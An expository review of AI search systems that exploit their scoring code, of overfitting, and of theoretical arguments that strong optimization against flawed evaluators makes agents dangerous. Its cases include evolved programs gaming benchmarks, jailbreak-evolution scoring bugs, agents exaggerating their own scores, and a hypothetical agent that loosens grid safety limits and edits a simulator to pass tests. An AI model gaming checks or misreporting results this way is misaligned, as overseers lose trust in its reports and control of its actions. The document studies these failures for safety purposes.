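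Researchers applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that it rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. The improvements include new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

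Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve on a problem about grids of zeros and ones. The goal is to fit in as many ones as possible without creating three rows and three columns that meet only in ones. A valid grid proves a lower bound on the maximum. In three cases, the new grid matched an upper bound that other mathematicians had already proved, which settles the exact value:

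- 116 ones in an 11 × 21 grid
- 121 ones in an 11 × 22 grid
- 132 ones in a 12 × 22 grid

The search also produced lower bounds for 41 other open sizes, for less than $30 per size. Bhan and colleagues suggest that many of these bounds may equal the true maximum. However, the search reached the known maximum in only four of the seven solved cases they tried, so some of the 41 can probably be improved.

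These results are reliable because a computer can check a grid exactly by testing every combination of three rows and three columns. A 12 × 22 grid has 338,800 such combinations. Two of the seven programs that reached a proven maximum do little more than print a stored grid. That would be cheating if the goal were a general method, but the goal here is only to find the grid.

The design of the score also protects it. Each program outputs two grids. The first scores −1 if it breaks the rule, and otherwise at least its number of ones. The second may break the rule and earns more credit the fewer violations it has, but never more than half a point. This partial credit helps guide the search but never outweighs one additional 1 in a valid grid.

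Partial credit is harder to get right in other problems. A mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few flat cuts as possible. The search was stuck because the score did not distinguish near misses from other failures. The natural fix was to reward solutions that sliced most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." A developer suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions but still favor complete ones.

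*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a paper that grew out of the study, stresses that AlphaEvolve found examples but didn't prove any theorems in its experiments. A mathematician still had to design a faithful score, spot the general pattern and prove it.

### Exploited scoring code

Poudel and colleagues document two exploits in detail. They used OpenEvolve to search for rules that decide which tokens to discard from a language model's cache. The cache stores intermediate results for every token the model reads, and for a long text it can take up as much memory as the model itself. The researchers scored each rule by how well a model still performed on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks.

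Two runs produced rules that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. With the full cache, the model scored 95.7. The researchers found this suspicious, so they checked which tokens the rules kept and found that the rules kept all of them.

The original program selected the k best tokens with `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`. `np.argpartition` reorders the whole list so that the k best tokens come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those k. An edit had removed `[-k:]`, so the function returned every token. The scoring code never compared the number of tokens returned with the number allowed.

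This exploit required no knowledge of Python, unlike the redefined length, because a random mutation could also delete five characters. It won because a rule that discards nothing will outscore almost any rule that discards tokens as required. Poudel and colleagues changed the scoring code to require exactly the allowed number of tokens, restored the missing characters and tested the two rules again. The rules scored 68.2 and 27.0, while an existing handmade method scored 69.2.

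The second exploit appeared in a run of 1,500 iterations. This time the code that selected the tokens was outside the region the model was supposed to edit. At iteration 1,073, the best program was a genuine rule that scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. An edit had removed the same five characters from the locked code.

The lock consisted only of comments marking the editable region. OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention them, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting edits outside the region, telling the model about the limit, and checking for outputs that have the wrong length or keep everything. They treat a rule that fails the length check as invalid and give it no score instead of a low one. They also report the program from iteration 1,073 as the result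 of the run, because the final program is an artifact.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found a similar gap in a public benchmark. The task is to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The benchmark checks that the listed transactions form a valid ordering, but not that the list includes all 100. Oved and colleagues ran three search strategies 40 times each, and the table shows the best program from each strategy over three workloads.

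| Search strategy | Score | Total time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick. At that rate, a researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and about a 15% chance in three. This is unusually direct evidence that more search uncovers more exploits, because the number of runs changed while the flaw and the strategy stayed the same.

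An exploit can also prevent the measurement, as when GenProg deleted the answer files. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past an AI system's safeguards. AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring code counted the missing responses as successes. The researchers changed the score so that a missing response counts as a failure. They compare the case to one that Georgiev and colleagues encountered in their mathematical work.

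### Gains that shrink on new tests

A program can also score too well through luck or because it fits the particular examples used for scoring. Kramár and colleagues saw this in their main project, which aimed to improve *probes*, small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activations, here to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The final one lowered the weighted error on test data from 3.5% to 2.5%, which the researchers estimated was about half of the possible improvement. The scores during the search had indicated a larger improvement.

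One cause was noise, since training the same probe design twice gives different results. The researchers believe that a large early gain came from lucky training runs. They reduced the problem by training each design several times before scoring it.

The test data also contained kinds of requests that the search had not optimized for. The starting probe missed 2.4% of a set of existing jailbreaks, the final evolved probe missed 11%, and an earlier evolved probe missed 42%. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted features would predict, the evolved probes were better overall but worse on a kind of request that the score left out.

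Gideoni and colleagues found larger drops when they searched for *scaffolds*, programs that combine several calls to a language model to solve a problem. They scored scaffolds on a 2024 mathematics contest and tested the best ones on the 2025 contest. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for every automated search method, but by only about 5 points for a simple majority vote over repeated answers. Harder questions therefore probably explain about half of the drop.

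The optimizer's curse can account for much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the random error in a scaffold's score to half a point would take more than 60 evaluations per question. The searches used three, which implies an error of about 2.2 points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it is. The researchers recommend retesting the top fifth of candidates with more repetitions, which they estimate costs half as much as testing every candidate that thoroughly. With this change and a more robust way of comparing scaffolds, their simplest search found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over 10 answers.

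Some gains carry over. On 20 standard bin-packing instances not used in the search, AgenticEvolve's programs used 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than the theoretical minimum, depending on the language model. Best Fit used 5.8% more, and a rule found by FunSearch, an earlier program-search system, used 5.3% more. But the item sizes in these instances follow the same distribution as in the instances used for scoring. Poudel and colleagues' best cache rule did worse when the task changed. It beat all the methods they compared at high compression on RULER, but in an exploratory test with questions about long books, it scored 2% with three quarters of the cache discarded, while an older method scored 34%.

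### How much credit the search deserves

A new record doesn't show that the evolutionary part of the system was needed to find it. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One is best-of-n sampling, which uses the scoring code to pick the best program. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and asks for new ones.

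Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and the second method did so on six. The second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, probably with a smaller budget. Cost limited the comparison to one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

Reformulating a problem helped more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three other methods also reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

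The strongest result on the other side is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap can't be credited to its search method alone. Bäuerle and colleagues report that experts got better results on kissing numbers by changing the task. The experts asked for a time-limited search that improved the sphere positions and the search procedure together, rather than asking for the positions directly.

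Poudel and colleagues acknowledge that evolution added little to their best cache rule. After several searches had stalled, they studied earlier methods and chose the rule's components from what they learned. This starting version already scored about 91.2. Evolution then adjusted two of its three weights, which raised the score by 0.2. Four runs of 500 iterations that started from a less similar program never found the same components.

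Claims that one search method beats another need similar care, because the ranking can change with the number of runs. On a task about the cost of sending data between cloud regions, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX ranked last of three strategies when each had one run, and first when each had 40. Many papers in the field compare methods on one to three runs.

### Remedies and why exploits still appeared

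The most basic precaution is to prevent the model from changing the scoring code. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models improve the software around an AI agent, lets the model read scores and expected answers but write only to its own files. It keeps the scoring programs and the iteration count on a separate host. This stops a program from rewriting its own score, but it wouldn't have stopped the redefined length or the missing transactions, because those programs gave the unmodified scoring code input that its author hadn't expected.

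Stricter checks on the output stop such cases once someone thinks of them. Counting the tokens, counting the transactions, and treating silence as failure all look like obvious checks in hindsight. They were probably left out of the cases above because no human programmer would submit a schedule with one transaction in it.

Exact arithmetic closes another loophole. Suppose a checker for the circle problem tolerates overlaps of 0.00001 to allow for rounding. A program could enlarge each of the 26 radii by half that amount and raise the total by 0.00013. The circle-packing results that Gideoni and colleagues list for ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve differ by 0.00012, so a tolerance that small could decide which one holds the record. Checking both packings with exact fractions would settle which one does. The grids of zeros and ones do not have this problem.

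Held-out tests that use the same scoring code catch luck and overfitting, but not exploits of that code. A program that schedules only one transaction out of 100 would score just as well on new workloads. Catching it requires a test that measures something different, such as how many transactions were completed. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking several measures that the search doesn't optimize.

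AlphaEvolve's developers also tried reviewing the user's setup before the run. A language model checks it against a list of known exploits, and the user can test the scoring code on a few programs. Bäuerle and colleagues report that this caught common mistakes but that exploits still often emerged during the search. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." A reviewer that works from a list of past exploits will tend to miss new kinds of exploit, and a search through thousands of programs has many chances to find one. The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence of how well such tools work.

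Inspection can continue during the run. In Vesper, a system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second AI agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the score. Flagged candidates can't become parents, which keeps their descendants from filling the population. But the second agent is also an imperfect evaluator. If it misses a kind of exploit, programs that use that exploit keep their high scores and continue to spread.

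Error messages can leak information too. A program could raise an error with statistics about the hidden test data in the message, which the model would then read. AgenticEvolve now returns mainly the error's type and location, a restriction Peng and colleagues added after their bin-packing runs. An audit of those runs found no access to the hidden data. The system still runs programs without an operating-system barrier around them.

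Kramár and colleagues and the mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study started with short runs, checked the results and fixed the scoring code before running longer searches. This takes little compute and removes the exploits that are easy to find, but it can't rule out an exploit that first appears after more than 1,000 iterations, or in one run out of 20.

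## What this implies for agents that plan against a learned evaluator

An exploit in scoring code usually costs a researcher some computing time. More is at stake when a system acts on the candidates it selects. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's software proposes many plans, a learned evaluator predicts how well each would turn out, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. The argument that stronger search makes such an agent dangerous has four premises:

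1. The evaluator has errors, so it scores some plans much higher than they deserve.
2. The agent can think of some of those plans and carry them out.
3. Stronger search makes the agent more likely to choose them.
4. Some of them do serious harm instead of merely failing.

Experiments support the first premise well. Reward models, process reward models and KataGo's network all gave high scores to bad candidates. Better evaluators made fewer of these errors but still made some.

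The second premise depends on what generates the plans. If a base model writes a certain exploit once in a million samples, a batch of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing it. Methods that build on earlier candidates can reach exploits too rare to sample directly, like the cache rule that appeared after more than 1,000 iterations of program search. But the agent must also be able to carry out the plan, and its operator can limit that by restricting the agent's access.

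The third premise often holds, but not always. Gao and colleagues measured a decline in true value under heavy selection, and AdaEvolve found its scheduling exploit in only two of 40 runs. But four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built did no harm as agents became more capable, and more search made KataGo somewhat less vulnerable to attack.

The fourth premise is mostly extrapolation. The exploits in earlier sections were usually useless rather than harmful, like the sorting program that returned an empty list. To be seriously harmful, a plan must have large effects on the world as well as a score that the evaluator mistakenly set too high. The experiments can't show how many overrated plans would have such effects, because most of the systems tested could only return an answer, write a program or act in a simulation.

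If all four premises hold, even very rare exploits could matter. Suppose one plan in a billion is a harmful exploit that gets the top score, and an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day. If it carries out the first plan it thinks of, it has about a 0.4% chance of choosing one within a year. If it picks the best of 1,000 plans each time, the chance is about 97%.

### Why small errors might matter more under strong search

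Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gives a general version of the third premise in *Goodhart's Curse*. He argues that a powerful agent maximizing a proxy will in effect seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value, even if the agent has no ill will. A more capable agent considers more options, so it can find smaller flaws in the proxy.

One remedy would be for the agent to treat its objective as uncertain and avoid plans whose value it can't judge. Yudkowsky replies that this caution may disappear as the agent learns. In his example, developers define human values in terms of what human brains want. At first the agent knows little about brains, so when people warn it not to kill a cat, it treats the warning as evidence and doesn't. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that, under the developers' definition, the best outcome is to give everyone heroin. When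 people shout "stop", the agent learns nothing new about the definition, so it carries on. The definition was wrong from the start, but the agent's earlier uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

The same problem could affect the uncertainty penalties described earlier. As an ensemble gets more data, its members' predictions may converge, even on a wrong answer, which shrinks the penalty.

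Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for his claim. He gives the normal distribution as a case where choosing the highest score is still the best policy.

*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates how stronger optimization can magnify the effect of a tiny change in an objective. Suppose we draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499. With 10 draws, the number we keep is at the upper end 51% of the time, compared with 49% if the reference point is 0.501. With 1,000 draws, the figures are 93% and 7%. Garrabrant concludes that developers need a much more precise understanding of a system that optimizes strongly, though he doesn't ask for certainty that it is safe.

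In this example, the numbers at the two ends have almost equal scores. Switching from one end to the other does harm only if their true values are very different. The danger to an agent therefore depends on whether its evaluator scores excellent and terrible plans almost equally, which the example can't show.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to state conditions under which strong optimization ends badly. In its model, an *outcome* is a complete record of what happens, such as every log entry and user request that a coding agent will ever see. A true reward scores each outcome, but the agent maximizes a proxy that its designers fixed before the agent learned about its environment. The paper calls such an objective *consequentialist* because it scores only outcomes, unlike an objective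 that rewards an agent for imitating human actions.

The model has two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average result when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward that has nothing to do with what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world to raise an arbitrary score. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where the primordial value is near zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

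They call a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a safety threshold between these baselines. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, in which case anything worse than doing nothing counts as a catastrophe. The theorem can therefore cover mild failures as well as disasters.

The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, V the safety threshold, and b the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's average result is at least V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

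$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{b}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-b}\right]$$

With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits.

| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Approximate file size |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

A human comparison between two outcomes gives at most one bit of information. If comparisons were the only source, the first case would require at least 2.3 million of them, about eight times as many as in the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. Collecting that many is feasible, but collecting 2.3 trillion is not. Attainability matters much more than the baseline b. Lowering b a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only raises the bracketed expression from 2.3 to 5.6 bits.

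A special case shows where the bound comes from. All outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and only one group is attainable, but the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in many different groups. If 1% of outcomes are safe, an arbitrary ranking puts a safe outcome first in 1% of the groups. Raising that share to 50% takes about 2.3 bits of information per group, or 2.3 million bits in all.

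### When limited optimization helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. Here the agent maximizes the expected proxy score minus a penalty on KL divergence from a safe starting policy. For any positive amount of information, some proxy, optimized at some strength, gives a result above the contemporary value. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so that there is something to gain by choosing among them.

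This result, called Goldilocks' Law, fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, and it gives a theoretical reason for limits on optimization, such as quantilization. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and optimization strength exist. The gain may be tiny, and developers would still need another way to find the right strength.

In the similar model from Aouad and colleagues, search against the best possible estimate of true value never does harm, because the base policy picks a response of average quality and selecting with poor information is no worse than that. In the model with the two baselines, doing nothing is much better than a typical attainable outcome, so an agent with poor information can do much worse by searching. Which model fits a real agent depends on how the outcomes it could reach compare with doing nothing.

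### Are the assumptions realistic?

The theorem assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. This is clearly false in practice. If two records of an electricity grid running normally differ by one log entry, they are almost certainly equally good.

Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which groups similar outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the attainability of a cell, the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable in a given environment. In the extreme case, an agent can reach either every outcome in a cell or none of them, so a cell is no more attainable than a single outcome and the bound stays just as large.

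The reply depends heavily on this last assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million. If the outcomes are attainable only together, the bound is still 2.3 million bits, but if they are attainable independently, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls below 4 bits. An agent can almost always keep a grid running normally in some way, even if it can't produce one exact sequence of log entries.

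But a broad description can hide important differences. "The grid runs normally" includes cases in which the agent has disabled the safety shutoffs and nothing has gone wrong yet. The strength of the bound depends on how broad a cell can be before it mixes good outcomes with bad ones. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. They haven't measured attainability for any real agent, and they leave a fuller treatment of generalization to later work.

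The first theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain. It therefore doesn't cover cases where operators deliberately make harmful outcomes harder to reach than harmless ones by denying the agent access to dangerous equipment.

The assumption of a fixed objective is easier to relax. Marklund and colleagues agree that developers would do better to keep updating the objective while the agent works. People could correct the agent as they watch it, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. They call this a candidate solution and leave open when it would work. For these updates to help, people must notice a problem before the damage is permanent, and the agent must keep treating their corrections as information, which the agent in Yudkowsky's heroin example stops doing.

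### Should agents search for plans that a grader rates highly?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that the mistake comes earlier, in the decision to build an agent whose goal is a high grade. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), he imagines a mother who can make her child care either about working hard or about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard. Only a child with the second motive benefits from deceiving her.

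The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent that searches all of them for the highest grade needs a grader that never badly overrates a plan, even one that would manipulate whoever does the grading. Turner doesn't think developers can build such a grader, and he thinks they don't need one because people don't plan this way. In most planning sessions, he considers at most three plans and spends most of his effort deciding what to think about. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of three plans gives a KL divergence of only about 0.4 nats from the plans he would otherwise have made.

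In his main example, developers want an agent that makes diamonds. If the agent cares about diamonds and can reflect on its own thinking, it will avoid lines of thought that are likely to fool it, because being fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds. It might still choose an overrated plan by accident, but an agent that cares about its grade has a reason to look for one.

Critics objected that planning is useful, so researchers will have to learn to use it safely unless they can persuade everyone to do without it. Another objection was that an agent that maximizes fully would beat one that holds back. Turner answered that full maximization wastes effort, because the agent has to defend its evaluator against plans that its own search keeps producing. Still, developers have an incentive to use some search, as Claude Opus 4's gains on software tasks showed.

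Others pointed out that people consider few plans, yet some still join cults or adopt destructive ideologies, often after sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas just as often. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for them, and said the examples had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but he didn't think this affected his case against agents that maximize a grade.

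Another objection is that developers can also make mistakes when they give an agent its values. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for producing them, it may learn to pursue pictures. Because the error is then in the agent's own goal, reflection would not lead the agent to correct it. Turner replied that values don't have to be exact, just as two people can both care about school even if one cares more about grades and the other about learning. This seems right for small differences in emphasis, but making pictures of diamonds is a different goal from making diamonds.

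One commenter thought small errors in an objective would fade instead of growing, because a realistic planner is very uncertain about the distant future. The commenter expected such a planner to use a softened rule, like the one in soft best-of-n, instead of always choosing the plan with the top score. Another replied that a softened rule still almost always picks a plan that scores far above the rest. With λ = 5, the rule picks a plan that scores one point above its only rival 99.3% of the time.

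Turner's argument is about what an agent is trying to do, so it offers less reassurance about systems in which a separate program picks the top-scoring plan. That program favors plans the evaluator overrates, whatever the base model's motives are. A well-motivated base model helps by proposing fewer plans that exploit the evaluator's errors, which allows more search before one is likely to appear. Choosing among three plans is mild selection only if the plans weren't already the product of strong selection. If developers trained the base model on the same evaluator, even the first plan it proposes may be an exploit.

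### Are exploits mostly harmless and easy to patch?

Developers have fixed some exploits after finding them. Sims stopped his creatures from scoring by falling over, and Poudel and colleagues fixed the cache exploit by checking the number of tokens. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases are benign and that developers can typically patch a reward once they have identified a failure, but they are concerned that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

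One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when sensor readings cross a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could easily forbid either change once they knew about it, but they might not find out until there is a major blackout.

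Specification gaming is no longer limited to toy systems. Program-search systems have exploited scoring code in real research, and the effects have also spread beyond test environments. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents that broke into an outside company's systems during a test seemed mainly motivated to learn how the test was scored. A commenter in the forum discussion *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* had argued earlier that almost none of the predicted failures had been demonstrated except specification gaming and a related problem called goal misgeneralization, and that even those two had appeared only in toy systems.

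*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for limiting how strongly general-purpose systems optimize, because developers can't tell where a proxy will break down until they reach that point. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since Gao and colleagues' curve correctly predicted results far beyond the data they had fitted it to. But their curve described averages over many prompts, and a fitted curve can't be used to predict a flaw that hasn't yet appeared in any sample. For an agent whose mistakes are hard to reverse, this is a good reason to increase search gradually and stop well before the measured peak.

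### How closely current agents fit the picture

The argument closely fits the web agents described earlier, which search explicitly over scored plans by simulating several actions before choosing one. It also applies to automated research agents, although they usually score finished experiments instead of predicted outcomes. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes such systems as maximizing a proxy score within a budget. It adds that running the same agents several times and keeping the best result raises the score without improving the agents, so readers of a leaderboard can't tell whether a system is better or only searched more.

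In other cases the agent runs the search itself. The agents in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with planted shortcuts, repeatedly edit a program, submit it to a fixed evaluator and record the score until their time runs out. Each agent still compares many candidates by score, although no separate algorithm chooses what to try next.

Many agents have no separate evaluator ranking their plans when they are in use. A language model may have been trained with a reward, but once deployed it reasons about a task, takes an action, reads the result and continues. Marklund and colleagues note that systems whose parameters are frozen after training don't explicitly optimize an objective when deployed, and they leave open when such systems are safe. Their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to most language-model agents, unless training has produced a model that behaves as if it were maximizing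 the proxy.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers some evidence on how models might begin to plan against an evaluator. It tested models on coding tasks for signs that they could predict what the evaluator would accept, as distinct from what would solve the task. In one environment, visible exploitation appeared only in models that had also developed this ability. Training on instructions and human feedback seemed to strengthen the ability, while safety behavior partly kept models from using it. A model that can predict its evaluator could compare plans by predicted score within its own reasoning. An operator can't weaken that kind of search by lowering n, the number of samples drawn in best-of-n sampling.

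Language models can search quite narrowly on their own, however. *Failing to Explore* (January 2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find high rewards. In one task, the reward formed a landscape of hills. With 36 queries, the model stopped exploring after fewer than 10 and settled near a hill that wasn't the best. In another, some branches of a tree offered good rewards early on but led nowhere, and the model followed them to the end instead of going back. Such a model would miss many good strategies, and probably many rare exploits too. Newer models may explore more widely.

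Agents can also carry an evaluator's errors from one task to the next. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimizing a model's parameters, the choice among its outputs, and persistent prompts that the system revises over time. An exploit written into a persistent prompt affects every later task until someone removes it, even if the system never samples more than one answer. Wahi shows that distance from the base model alone doesn't determine which of the three is most vulnerable, because that also depends on where the evaluator's errors lie.

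### What happens when agents search for longer

The clearest test of the third premise would give agents more search against the same flawed evaluator and measure the true value of what they choose. Some recent experiments with research agents come close. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), agents at Meta competed in 30 machine-learning contests. The system evolved a population of programs, with eight agents writing changes in parallel. The proxy in such contests is a program's score on validation data, and the true value is its score on separate test data.

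Earlier systems of this kind had stopped improving or got worse within about a day. Choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The Meta team suspected measurement errors, whereas researchers had blamed overfitting, in which programs fit the validation data too closely. Some agents exaggerated the scores they reported for their own programs, bugs inflated other scores, and different random splits of the data made some programs look better than they were.

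The team therefore fixed the data splits once and divided the labeled data into three parts:

- 80% for training
- 10% for scoring programs during the search
- 10% for choosing the final program

The agents never saw the labels in the last two parts, and a separate process did all the scoring. With these changes, the average result rose from the 81.5th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. The best earlier system reached the 72.7th percentile. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorization of the data, had caused the earlier declines.

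This is good evidence that longer search doesn't have to make results worse when the evaluator is sound. It doesn't show that the earlier problem was harmless noise. Random errors of equal size would slow improvement without reversing it, while a bug that gives a bad program a high score acts like the rare flaw discussed earlier. Tripling the search time added less than two percentile points, although gains are harder near the top of a ranking.

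In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested research agents based on Claude on eight datasets, with tasks from image classification to language modeling. Under ordinary instructions, the agents overfitted little. In one version, agents learned only whether a new model beat the best so far, and they did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores.

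Limiting feedback also limits how far a search can fit the quirks of its validation data. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the measured accuracy of the seventh improvement is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. For the first improvement, the margin is 2.4 points. By the same formula, making 100 times as many attempts would widen the seventh improvement's margin by only about half, to about 7.1 points.

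The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points where the score had improved, the score was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. To detect this exploitation, they had another agent summarize each strategy in a short prompt, then asked a new agent to reproduce the result without the validation data. The new agent mostly reproduced the genuine improvements, but not the gains from exploiting the data. The test caught every case of exploitation and wrongly flagged 9% of the other cases. Like the held-out tests used in program search, these safeguards catch overfitting but not errors in the metric itself.

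More compute doesn't always make search stronger. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents and found no significant association between how much compute an agent used and its final performance. A simple agent that always built on its best result so far nearly matched the best tree-search agent. In an experiment, varying only an agent's compute budget may therefore barely change how strongly the agent optimizes.

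None of these research-agent experiments tests the full argument about dangerous planning. The agents optimized measured results on machine-learning tasks, and the worst outcome was a poor model. Testing the fourth premise would require agents that search increasingly hard against a learned evaluator of real-world consequences, in an environment where researchers can measure the harm without letting it happen.
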